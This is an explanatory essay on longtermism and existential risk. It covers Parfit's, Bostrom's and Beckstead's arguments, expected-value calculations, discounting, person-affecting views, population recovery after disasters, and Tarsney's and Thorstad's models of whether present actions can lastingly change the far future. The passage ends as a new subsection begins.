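# Why humanity neglects the long-run future, and whether better reasoning could help

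## What neglecting the long-run future means

The long-run future is everything from about a century from now to the end of humanity and its descendants. Recorded history covers about 5,000 years. The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill note in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) that humanity has more than 200,000 years left if it lasts only as long as a typical mammalian species, and that the Earth may stay habitable for another billion. Many philosophers and some economists think that what happens in that time matters more than almost anything else people can affect, that humanity gives it very little thought or money, and that this is a mistake.

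That view contains three claims. The importance claim is that the long-run future matters a great deal to what people should do now. The shortfall claim is that it gets less attention and money than it should. The cause claim is that the shortfall comes from errors of reasoning or bad incentives rather than a reasonable choice to spend the money on something else.

People hold these claims in different combinations. Someone can think the distant future is enormously important but deny that there is a shortfall, because she doubts that anyone alive today can do anything useful about it. Someone else can give no weight to future generations and still think governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, since those catastrophes would kill people who are alive now. A third person could accept both the importance and the shortfall but reject the usual explanation of the causes, because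 people may understand the stakes well enough and prefer to look after themselves. If so, the cause would be selfishness rather than confusion, and teaching people to reason better would do little about it.

### Existential risk, expected value and longtermism

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first defined the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they threaten (one person, a group, or all of humanity) and whether the victims can recover. A car theft and a fatal car crash can each affect a single person, but the victim can recover only from the theft. An existential risk threatens all of humanity with an outcome from which it could not recover, one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". If that outcome occurs, it is called an existential catastrophe.

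Extinction is the obvious case. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) adds a worldwide collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and a dystopia with no way out. Because the damage must be permanent, many terrible events don't qualify. Bostrom considers a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style regime lasting ten years, recoverable, though he calls both extremely horrible. Ord estimates about a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years, but only about a 1-in-1,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the same period.

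The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a household has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a fire that would cost it $300,000, its expected loss is $300 a year. A device that halves the chance of fire is worth $150 a year to the household, even though in almost any given year it will do nothing. By the same arithmetic, a small chance of a vast loss can outweigh a likely but modest one, and much of the case for caring about the long run relies on this. People disagree about how far to trust the calculation when the probabilities are tiny. Greaves and MacAskill think their argument could do without most of its assumptions, but that it may not be able to do without the one about how to treat very small probabilities.

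Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Greaves and MacAskill think humanity is in the position of a teenager choosing what to study and how hard to work, and is behaving imprudently. The teenager's choices matter mainly for the decades that follow, and hardly at all for how much fun the teenager has this term. In the talk *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure*, Ord (2020) says that if humanity's whole span were one human life, a four-year election cycle would last about four hours, and a politician thinking three elections ahead would be planning for half a day.

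A teenager who neglects the future is foolish by their own standards, because the person who studies hard is the same person who later enjoys the career. But people living in the year 5000 are not us, so we need a separate argument to show whether neglecting them is foolish, wrong, or neither.

Greaves and MacAskill defend a stronger version of longtermism, called strong longtermism, on which impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. They apply it to "the most important decision situations", mainly how a society or an individual spends unrestricted money and how someone chooses a career. In those situations, they argue, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good then than in the next hundred years or so. This is a claim about which options are better. They then argue separately for a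 matching claim about what people ought to do, because someone could accept that an option is best but deny any duty to take it.

Even the strong version may be a more limited claim than it seems. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form. A more expansive form would hold that there are many ways to improve the far future, and that these determine the value of our options in nearly every choice, even after society has put substantial resources into the problem. They reach no firm conclusion on which form is more plausible. Many philosophers reject both forms or accept them only with conditions. The literature guide on PhilPapers, an online bibliography of philosophy, lists direct objections to longtermism and work on whether it still holds given risk aversion, egalitarian theories of value and several other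 commitments.

### Too little by what standard?

To neglect a problem is to give it less attention or money than some standard would justify, so anyone who alleges neglect has to say which standard they mean. Bostrom complained in 2002 that scholars had written more about the life-habits of the dung fly than about existential risks. But a small amount of research on existential risks could be the right amount, and comparing it with the small amount on dung flies does not show whether it is too little. Most of this debate relies on two standards.

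Under the present-generation standard, spending on protection is valued only by its benefit to people now alive. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply something close to this standard to the United States. They expect a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters to cost under $400 billion over a decade. Using the methods American agencies already use to value safety regulations, they estimate that the package would be worth at least $646 billion to Americans, including about $517 billion to those alive today. By this estimate, the government underspends even if future generations do not matter.

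The argument's weak point is Shulman and Thornley's assumption that the package would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. They defend that figure as a low bar (their own best guess is 0.5 points), but it rests on judgement rather than measurement. By simple proportion, if the true effect were below about 0.08 points and their other assumptions stayed fixed, the benefit to living Americans would no longer cover the $400 billion. Those assumptions are deliberately cautious, so there is some margin for error.

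The impartial standard counts the value of spending to everyone affected, whenever they live. It requires much more, particularly if one adds the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist. Shulman and Thornley suggest that a government acting on that premise might pay researchers large salaries to avoid technologies that carry even a very small existential risk. It could also build self-sustaining underground colonies, whose residents would be permanently cut off from everyone else and trained to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut spending on things like Social Security, parks and the arts. They conclude that no democracy could adopt and keep such a policy. A critic reviewing Ord's book in The New York Review of Books also objects on moral grounds, arguing that if we must weigh the full value of humanity's potential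 future in every decision, we risk becoming "moral slaves to that future" and neglecting people who will actually live in the next few centuries.

The present-generation and impartial standards differ most clearly on refuges. A bunker meant to restart civilisation after a catastrophe does very little for most people alive today, so a country without one may be neglecting nothing by the present-generation standard, but could be making a serious omission by the impartial one. Pandemic surveillance, however, protects both the living and their descendants, so a country that skimps on it probably falls short by both standards.

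The same split applies to explanations of neglect. If people underrate the chance of a nuclear war, they will leave themselves underprotected, and that error helps to explain a shortfall by either standard. If they judge the chance correctly but care little about anyone born after 2150, that explains why they fall short of the impartial standard, but not why they would fail to protect themselves. Which of these shortfalls is bigger matters a good deal in practice. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government funding every catastrophe-preventing measure that passes ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one guided by strong longtermism. If they are right, most of the shortfall that matters for the long run is also a shortfall by the present-generation standard, and one can object to it without settling how much moral weight future people have.

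### Errors, incentives and different values

The claim that poor reasoning causes this neglect depends on what counts as a failure of reasoning. Failures can be of epistemic rationality, which is forming accurate beliefs given the evidence, or of instrumental rationality, which is choosing effective means to one's goals, whatever they are.

In the household fire example, an owner who puts the yearly chance of fire at one in a million when her evidence supports one in a thousand has an epistemic problem. A second owner knows the odds and badly wants to keep his house, but has left a $20 smoke alarm in its box, so his problem is instrumental. A third also knows the odds and has no alarm, but his reasoning is sound, because his house is being demolished next week and he has no stake in it.

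Someone who understands the risks to humanity but does not care about distant descendants is in the position of the man across the road. One can think him callous, as many moral philosophers would, but it does not follow that he is irrational. A person can also reach his position without being indifferent. In an interview with Muehlhauser, *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead describes strict person-affecting views, on which the fact that a person would have a good life is no reason in itself to bring that person into existence. On such a view, the existence of future generations matters only if it somehow benefits people who are alive now or who lived in the past. Beckstead rejects the view, but a person can hold it for considered reasons, with no mistaken beliefs about nuclear weapons or viruses.

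Values and errors are harder to tell apart than these cases suggest. Beckstead argues that moral intuitions are less reliable than most of us would hope. He points to the long record of societies accepting practices that now look absurd, to experiments in which irrelevant factors sway moral judgements, and to deep inconsistencies among common convictions. He concludes that we should be especially wary of an intuition that fits the pattern of a known bias, even when we feel sure of it. So if a person's low concern for future people shifts with details that she herself considers irrelevant, we should not assume that it is one of her basic values. This seems right, though the same test applies to longtermists' own intuitions.

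Bad incentives can produce a shortfall even when everyone involved reasons well. Bostrom pointed out early on that reducing existential risk is a global public good, meaning that every country benefits whether or not it helped to pay. On Shulman and Thornley's conservative figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut catastrophic risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but well worth it for a group of countries that split the bill. A government that declines to pay for it alone has correctly weighed its own costs and benefits. The countries need an agreement to share the cost, and more accurate beliefs would not by themselves produce one.

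Bostrom's first attempt to explain why so few people worked on existential risk also gave a mix of reasons. He suggested that many of the gravest risks come from future technologies that people had only recently begun to understand, that the subject is speculative and cuts across disciplines, and that people dislike thinking seriously about something so depressing. Only the last looks like a bias. The others describe a new and difficult field, which a researcher might sensibly avoid.

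### How the idea developed

Serious discussion of human extinction goes back to about 1900, according to Ord, when H. G. Wells lectured on ways that humanity might fail. It grew after 1945, when atomic scientists, and then Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, asked whether nuclear weapons could cause human extinction. As far as Ord knows, the journalist Jonathan Schell was the first to argue, in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), that losing everyone is far worse than losing almost everyone, because it destroys the future as well as the present. Schell thought nuclear war might kill everyone by wrecking the ozone layer. That theory has not held up, but his moral point did not depend on it. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known version of the point at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills them all.

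Bostrom's 2002 paper widened the subject from extinction to every kind of permanent ruin. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003) he argued that total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being, implies that we should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky linked the subject to psychology in a chapter on how known cognitive biases might distort people's judgement of global risks.

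Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argued for the importance claim from broader premises than Bostrom's. Ord's *The Precipice* brought the subject to general readers in 2020 and put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, was the first peer-reviewed collection on longtermism and includes Shulman and Thornley's chapter. Its contributors, both critics and supporters, ask whether any version of longtermism is true, how far anyone can predict or control the far future, which priorities would follow, and what this would mean for political and legal institutions.

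## The argument that long-run outcomes matter most

The case for the importance claim has three premises.

1. The future could contain vastly more lives than the present.
2. Those lives count as much as the lives of people today.
3. Some things that people can do now would change how the future goes, and the change would last.

If all three are true, those actions' effects on the distant future probably matter more than their effects on people alive today. The argument doesn't apply to every choice. Where someone shops this afternoon may have enormous consequences over centuries, but nobody can tell which shop would lead to better ones.

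### Parfit, Bostrom and Beckstead

Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and he asked which of the two differences is greater. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and the second would kill 80 million more. If only the present generation counts, the difference between peace and the first war is therefore 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the second also prevents everyone who would have lived later from existing. He compared humanity's whole possible history on Earth to a single day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed.

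Alexandrie and Eden (2023) write in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that later studies of the cost-effectiveness of preventing asteroid strikes, pandemics and climate disasters rely on the same reasoning. That reasoning assumes the survivors of the smaller war would eventually rebuild, which is less certain than it seems.

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" argues that a total utilitarian should care far more about whether humanity ever settles space than about how soon. If humanity could one day support huge populations across space, each year of delay loses some of them, but never getting there would lose far more. Ord later estimated that, because space is expanding, each year of delay puts about 0.00000002% of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. On that estimate, which Alexandrie and Eden (2025) use in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*,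 raising the chance of ever settling space by one percentage point would be worth a delay of at least 50 million years.

Few people are total utilitarians, however. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) tried to reach a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. He argued that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, that the expected value of the future is therefore astronomically great, and that some available actions would shape its course to a "not-ridiculously-small" degree. He concluded that, from a global perspective, doing what is best for the path our descendants follow matters most. That path includes how well civilisation goes as well as whether it survives.

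Beckstead limited the thesis to good and bad consequences, which may not be all of morality, and he used "humanity" to include any valuable successors we might have, whatever their species. He also didn't think everyone should spend their time thinking about the far future. A person's life may go better if they concentrate on something other than how well it is going, and the same could be true of humanity.

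### A worked example

Suppose that humanity lasts another million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical species, and that 10 billion people live in each of those 10,000 centuries. That makes 100 trillion future lives. Cutting the risk of imminent extinction by one in a million would then save, in expectation, 100 million future lives but only about 8,000 of the people alive now, and it would almost certainly make no difference to anyone.

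The example doesn't require confidence that humanity will last a million years. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) reach the same 10¹⁴ by giving humanity a 0.1% chance of surviving for the billion years that the Earth stays habitable. The argument depends on the expected number of future lives, which pessimism reduces surprisingly little. Becoming 50% sure that there will be no future people only halves that number. But Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 1% chance of a trillion people living in each century for 100 million years multiplies it by 100.

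The largest scenarios therefore dominate the estimate. One calculation they cite gives 10³⁶ future lives if biological humans settle the Milky Way, so even a 0.01% chance of this adds 10³² to the expected number. They use 10²⁴ as their main estimate, though they think it is too low. They recognise that many readers will distrust an argument that depends on small chances of space settlement or conscious computers, so they repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and with the 10¹⁴ of the worked example. For comparison, they use insecticide-treated bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000.

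| Expected lives gained per $100 | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Research and policy on the safety of advanced AI | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Bed nets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

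If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, bed nets are about 800 times as cost-effective as asteroid detection and slightly more cost-effective than pandemic preparedness. Only AI safety does better than bed nets, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence supports its figures. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion would remove 1% of that risk. So for someone who gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds, the conclusion depends on how much risk a given sum of money removes, as well as on the size of the future.

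Estimates of that differ enormously. Greaves and colleagues cite a 2007 estimate by Matheny that a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids would halve a one-in-a-million risk of an extinction-level strike. Assuming 10¹⁴ future lives, that works out to $400 per life saved. Under the same assumption, the asteroid row in the table implies more than $3 million per life. The first project deflects asteroids and the second searches for them, but the two estimates also use very different assumptions about risk. Greaves and MacAskill put the remaining chance of a collision this century with an asteroid over 10 km wide at 1 in 150 million, and assume that only 1% of such collisions would kill everyone.

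The calculation also assumes that future lives will be good on the whole. If they contain more suffering than happiness, the same calculation becomes an argument against prolonging humanity's future.

### What is best and what people ought to do

Even if the arithmetic is right, people may have no duty to choose the best option. Greaves and colleagues imagine a child who asks a passer-by to wade into a shallow pond and fetch her football. Getting it back might well please her more than ruining his clothes would bother him, but he does nothing wrong by refusing. But if the child herself is drowning, he has to go in. They propose that when one option is much better than the rest and requires little extra sacrifice from the person choosing, that person must take it. They think protecting the long-run future is like rescuing the drowning child, because the stakes are so high and the personal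 sacrifice is fairly small.

Greaves and MacAskill add that a duty to choose the best option applies only if that option breaks no serious side-constraint. Side-constraints are moral rules, such as the rule against killing, that hold even when breaking them would do more good. Even if the French Revolution helped to bring about liberal democracy, they argue, this would not justify the guillotine, because the rule against killing is close to absolute and there is nearly always another way to get the same long-term benefit.

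The duty is most plausible when someone has already decided to give away a fixed sum and only has to choose where it goes. It is less clear how much people should give up in total. Greaves and MacAskill accept that there may be a limit to the sacrifice morality can demand, but they think rich societies are far from reaching it.

Some philosophers deny that tiny benefits to a great many people can add up to a duty. Money spent today gives any particular future person only a tiny chance of a better life. Greaves and MacAskill reply that one citizen's vote, or one Briton's decision to fight in the Second World War, also made only a tiny difference to any other person's prospects, yet at least some people in such situations clearly have a duty to act. But they acknowledge that neither the voter nor the soldier gives up a chance to save many identified people. A government that moves money from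 hospitals to asteroid detection might give up that chance, so their examples don't fully answer the objection.

### The future as an area under a curve

The worked example treats the future as all or nothing, but people might also change how good it is or how quickly it improves. To compare these possibilities, Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws the future as a curve. The horizontal axis is time, and the height of the curve, v(t), is the value of humanity at time t. For a classical utilitarian, that would be all the happiness in the world at that moment minus all the suffering. If humanity ends at time τ, the total value of its future, V, is the area under the curve, which equals the average height v̄ multiplied by the duration:

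V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt = v̄ × τ

If v₀ is the value of the present year, this century is worth about 100 × v₀. If the whole future lasts τ years and has an average value of v̄ per year, it is worth (v̄ / v₀) × (τ / 100) times as much as this century. For a future of a million years whose average year is twice as good as the present one, that is 2 × 10,000, or 20,000, times as much.

An action's value is the area between the curves with and without it. Cutting the risk of immediate extinction by one in a thousand is worth a thousandth of the whole area, which in this example equals 20 centuries at today's level.

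Suppose instead that faster progress brings humanity to every later stage one year early. If humanity still ends on the same date, it skips a year at today's level and gains a year at the final level. If the final year is twice as good as this one, the net gain is worth one year at today's level. Making the future ten times longer would make the cut in extinction risk ten times as valuable, but would not make arriving a year early any more valuable.

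If faster progress also brings humanity's end forward by a year, humanity loses a year. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord argues that we know too little about whether progress hastens that end to assume that general progress is good in the long run. He suggests either learning more about this or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others.

The framework requires that value can be added up and that each part of it belongs to a particular time. Total utilitarians can use it, as can people with several rival views, but it doesn't suit someone who cares about the average well-being of everyone who ever lives. It also leaves out rights and duties. It implies that, other things being equal, a future a thousand times as long is a thousand times as good. Some philosophers reject this because they think each further flourishing century adds less than the one before. Beckstead treats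 their view as one of the two strongest objections to his argument, but argues that it faces extreme difficulties.

### Discounting

Economists usually give later costs and benefits less weight. The standard formula, named after the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, splits the yearly discount rate r into two parts:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less useful as people get richer. The rate of pure time preference, δ, is how much less a benefit counts each year merely because it comes later.

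The ηg part applies to money. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year, η is 1.5 and δ is zero. The discount rate is then 3%, and a $1,000 benefit a century from now is worth about $50 today. The people who receive it will be about seven times richer than we are, so the money will benefit them less. Ord adds that money spent now can't be invested in the meantime. Neither reason applies to welfare, since a year of pain is as bad for a rich person as for a poor one. A longtermist can therefore accept the ηg part in full. If a catastrophe left future people poorer than we are, g would be negative, and the ηg part would give their dollars more weight than ours.

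The δ part discounts welfare, with extreme effects over long periods. At 5% a year, one life now counts as much as about 39 billion lives in 500 years (1.05⁵⁰⁰), nearly five times the world's present population. By the same rule, someone in 1526 should have preferred saving one contemporary to saving everyone alive today.

Much lower rates of pure time preference also defeat the argument for longtermism. The worked example assumes 10 billion people a century, or 100 million a year. At a rate of 1% a year, the 100 trillion future lives count for only as much as about 10 billion lives today, and more than 60% of that weight falls within the next hundred years. Cutting extinction risk by one in a million is then worth 10,000 lives rather than 100 million. This is why Greaves and MacAskill call a zero rate nearly essential to their case.

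To show that welfare deserves no discount, Greaves and colleagues ask whether it would be better to save one person from torture in ten years' time or two people in a hundred years' time. Surely it is better to save the two. But anyone with a rate of pure time preference below about 0.8% a year would agree, so the example counts against high rates but doesn't show that the rate should be zero. Challenging lower rates requires a longer interval. At 0.5% a year, one life outweighs about 68 billion lives 5,000 years later, and any constant positive rate has similar implications over a long enough period.

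The best defence of favouring the present appeals to relationships rather than to time itself. Parents may put their own children before strangers, and perhaps people may likewise put their contemporaries before those who will live long after them. Greaves and MacAskill accept that some plausible theories of partiality have this result, but doubt that they discount the future enough to undermine longtermism. Partiality also gives little support to discounting the future by a fixed percentage each year, since someone born in 7000 is hardly more of a stranger to us than someone born in 6000. Counting each living person a thousand times as much as a future one would weaken the argument a good deal, but the one-in-a-million cut would still be worth 100,000 present lives.

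Other defenders say that public policy should follow what people want, and that people are impatient. Ord replies that someone who chooses one treat today over two later may only be showing weakness of will, and that people seem roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others.

A zero discount rate might also require each generation to live poorly and save for the many that follow. That is a real problem, but a limit on how much people are morally required to sacrifice would solve it without implying that later suffering is less bad.

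Discounting can also account for risk, since humanity may not survive to enjoy a distant benefit. Ord agrees that this risk matters but would include it in the probabilities of different futures. A fixed yearly discount would treat the risk as unchangeable, even though a policy may aim to reduce it.

Some economists have argued that we have to discount future value because otherwise an endless future would have infinite value and we could not compare choices. Discounting does not guarantee a finite total, though, since value could grow as fast as the discount shrinks it. Ord avoids the problem by considering only futures that end.

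Almost all moral philosophers favour a zero discount rate for welfare. Economists are more divided. In a survey of academic experts on discounting that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% agreed with a zero rate. The arguments for a zero rate look stronger than those against it, but the case for strong longtermism is unusually sensitive to this assumption, and someone confident of even a small, constant positive rate can reasonably reject strong longtermism.

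### People who might never exist

Someone can reject every form of time discounting and still deny that extinction would be a loss on the scale of 10¹⁴ lives. On a person-affecting view, people who never exist lose nothing by it, so extinction does not harm the generations that would have followed.

Person-affecting views are attractive in ordinary life. If a couple could have a happy child but decide not to, they do not seem to have wronged anybody. But most people also think it would be wrong to have a child who is certain to suffer terribly. Asymmetric person-affecting views accommodate both judgements by counting miserable new lives as bad and happy new lives as neutral.

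That creates a problem for asymmetric views when the choice is between extinction and a mostly good future, a case Beckstead uses to test them. Any realistic future will include some miserable lives. If those lives count against the future and the happy lives count for nothing, a future in which nearly everyone flourishes is worse than extinction.

Climate policies change how people work and travel, which changes who meets whom and which children they have. On the narrowest person-affecting views, we cannot compare outcomes that contain different people, so a government that condemned everyone in 2300 to misery would have made nothing worse. Greaves and MacAskill think that this makes the narrow views implausible. On wider versions, we pair up the people in the two outcomes and compare the two lives in each pair, so the miserable future counts as worse. But if one outcome is extinction, there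 is nobody to pair with the people in the other, so someone who holds a wide view can still deny that failing to create them is a loss.

Rejecting person-affecting views also raises a problem. If every extra good life makes the world better, then an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller population whose lives are wonderful. The total view implies this, which philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. Philosophers have also shown that no theory of population can satisfy every intuition that most people share. The person-affecting view is therefore a serious option despite its problems.

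If a person-affecting view is right, extinction is still terrible for the people it kills. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* illustrates this with a world population of 7.6 billion. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 7,600 lives in expectation. If society will pay $4,000 to save a life, which is what it costs to save one with bed nets, the cut is worth about $30 million. If all 10¹⁴ future lives count, as they do on the total view, it is worth about $400 billion. So a person-affecting view can still support some spending to prevent extinction, but only a small fraction of what the total view would support.

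It also leaves a case for improving the long-run future in ways that don't depend on creating more people. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a dictator who uses advanced AI to make his rule permanent. A huge number of people may live under either that regime or a better one, so preventing it would change how well they live without greatly changing how many there are. Greaves and colleagues make a similar point about permanent damage from climate change. On all but the narrowest person-affecting views, these changes can matter enormously. Someone who holds such a view could therefore remain a longtermist but would worry less about extinction and more about lasting oppression and poverty.

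### Whether extinction is a special case

Total utilitarians have usually given special priority to preventing extinction, for Parfit's reason that humanity can recover from any lesser catastrophe. Alexandrie and Eden accept for the sake of argument that all good lives count equally, and ask whether the population would recover.

They suppose that governments care only about the present generation and move money between risks until the last dollar spent on each does equal good for people now alive. A donor who cares about every generation should then focus on preventing disasters that would destroy a large share of future lives relative to the share of present lives. For extinction, this ratio is 1, because all present and future lives are lost. For a war that kills half the world, it is close to zero if the population soon recovers, since only a few generations are smaller. But if every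 later generation is also half the size it would have been, the ratio is 1, and preventing the war is as good a use of the donor's money as preventing extinction.

Which of these happens depends on how many children the survivors have. In Thomas Malthus's model, natural resources limit the population. After a disaster the survivors have more land each, become richer and have larger families until the population reaches its old limit. If social norms determine family size, the survivors have no reason to have more children than before, and the loss is permanent. In the Barro-Becker model, the main economic model of modern fertility, workers earn higher wages because they are scarce. Higher wages make children easier to afford, but parents also give up more pay for the time they spend raising them. The second effect can be strong enough that the population ends up proportionally smaller than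 it was just after the disaster.

A summary of the 2025 chapter on the Effective Altruism Forum gives figures for this effect. An AI model wrote the summary, and Alexandrie skimmed it without noticing errors. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, a disaster that kills more than about 13% of people reduces the long-run population by an even larger percentage. The ratio of the long-run loss to the initial loss peaks at just under 2.4 for a disaster that kills about 35% of people, which implies a long-run population more than 80% smaller. They treat these numbers as showing only that such an effect is possible.

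If a disaster destroys people and capital in equal proportion, the survivors have as much to work with per person as before. For example, a nuclear war might kill half the population and wreck half the factories and farmland. The survivors' wages and wealth would stay the same, so in these models they would have no economic reason to have larger families, and the population would remain half what it would have been without the war.

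Parfit's comparison reverses if a war that kills 99% of people also leaves every later generation 99% smaller. Going from peace to that war would then lose 99 times as much as going from that war to extinction, even when all future generations count.

But no model of fertility will probably hold for a million years. Norms about family size have changed a great deal in the last two centuries, and Malthus's model could apply again if land or energy eventually limits growth. Alexandrie and Eden say that their estimates deserve considerable caution and depend on the causes of population change staying stable far into the future. Their framework also assumes that governments already divide their money sensibly between risks. If governments overlook extinction in particular, there may be unusually cheap ways to prevent it, and the ratio would understate the value of those measures.

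A donor also cannot always choose between preventing extinction and preventing smaller disasters. Better pandemic surveillance reduces the chance of a mild outbreak, of one that kills a third of humanity, and of one that kills everyone. If humanity might not recover from losing a third of its population, much of the long-run value of surveillance may come from making such an outbreak less likely.

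## Whether present actions can predictably change the far future

People can easily change the far future in ways that don't matter. Tarsney points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) that a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground will probably still be there in a million years. The argument for longtermism depends on people being able to make changes that last, that matter, and that they can recognise in advance as improvements. If no such changes are possible, doing nothing to change the long-run future is neither a mistake nor neglect, however many people will live in it.

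The philosopher G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that nobody who thinks rationally about consequences would rely on a forecast that went beyond a few centuries. Tarsney thinks the obstacle to predictably changing the far future is ignorance rather than lack of power. Someone who knew the exact chance of every consequence of every action could write instructions for the world's leaders, and include enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow the instructions.

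### How long a difference lasts

Tarsney considers attempts to put the world into a better state that will then persist. Such an attempt changes the far future only if the worse state would also have persisted without it. If a reform would have happened ten years later anyway, achieving it now makes only ten years' difference.

In Tarsney's main example, a foundation could spend $1 million on health programmes in poor countries and gain about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in good health. It could instead fund pandemic research, hoping to make humanity more likely to survive the next thousand years. Tarsney needs three numbers to estimate the benefit after those thousand years.

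- The increase in the chance of survival, p. He assumes that if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they could raise it by at least one percentage point. The foundation's $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.
- The value of each year of survival, v. He uses 6 billion QALYs, roughly what humanity enjoys now.
- The yearly rate, r, of events that cancel the difference. A later catastrophe might kill everyone anyway. Or, had humanity died out, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived from elsewhere and taken its place.

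The chance that no such event has happened after t years is e^(−rt), so r works like a discount rate. If humanity stays on Earth, the expected benefit is

p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt ≈ pv / r

The approximation fails only when r is so low that the Earth would probably become uninhabitable first. With these numbers, pv is 0.00012 QALYs a year. To match the health programmes, the difference would have to last more than 80 million years on average, so r would have to be below about 1.2 in 100 million. Tarsney calls this extremely demanding, since the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth may alone exceed that figure.

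He also considers a future in which people start settling other stars in a thousand years. They travel at a tenth of the speed of light, and 300 million people live around each star. The number of stars they can reach grows roughly with the cube of time, so a lasting difference becomes far more valuable. The table gives the benefit of the pandemic research as a multiple of the benefit of the health programmes.

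| Yearly rate of cancelling events | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

With space settlement, the research does more good if r is below about 1 in 7,400 a year, which Tarsney finds plausible but not obvious. He also deliberately chose a low value for p. If $1 million instead bought a one-in-ten-billion improvement in the chance of survival, and the solar system eventually supported 100 times as much value as the Earth does today, the research would do more good even without interstellar settlement, as long as r was below 0.6% a year.

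Nobody knows r, and Tarsney argues that we should average over its possible values rather than pick one. Someone might think space settlement has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and that, if it does, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is 1 in a million or lower. Together these give a one-in-a-million chance of a benefit 47 million times as large as that of the health programmes, so the research still has 47 times their expected benefit. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism holds if we are willing to maximise expected value. But in this example the foundation's money has only about a 2 in 10²⁰ chance of producing the benefit that puts the research ahead.

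The model also affects what longtermists should work on. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, 99% of the benefit arrives within about a million years, so there would be little point in planning for the next billion. Tarsney also suspects that preventing extinction is a better choice than reforming institutions or values, because later generations can undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if we fail.

### Why high risk can make prevention less valuable

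Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), starts from a simple model developed by Ord. Each century of human existence has value v, and each century carries the same risk r of extinction. (Here r is a rate per century and covers only extinction.) The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, that is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

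Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks as they are. Our chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

If every century carries the same existential risk, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is high, there is more of it to remove, but the future we save is likely to be shorter. Halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk therefore both gain half a century's worth of value, and removing all of this century's risk gains only one century's worth.

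This undermines the worked example in the previous section, which assumed that humanity would last a million years if it escaped the immediate danger. If the risk instead stays at one in six per century, Ord's estimate for this century, humanity can expect only five more centuries after this one. At 10 billion lives a century, a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk then saves 50,000 future lives rather than 100 million. That is still more than the 8,000 present lives it saves, but far too few to make the far future overwhelmingly important. Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024) argues that correcting three common mistakes greatly lowers leading estimates of the value of reducing existential risk, and may threaten the case for such work altogether.

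Thorstad tries several ways to rescue the original conclusion.

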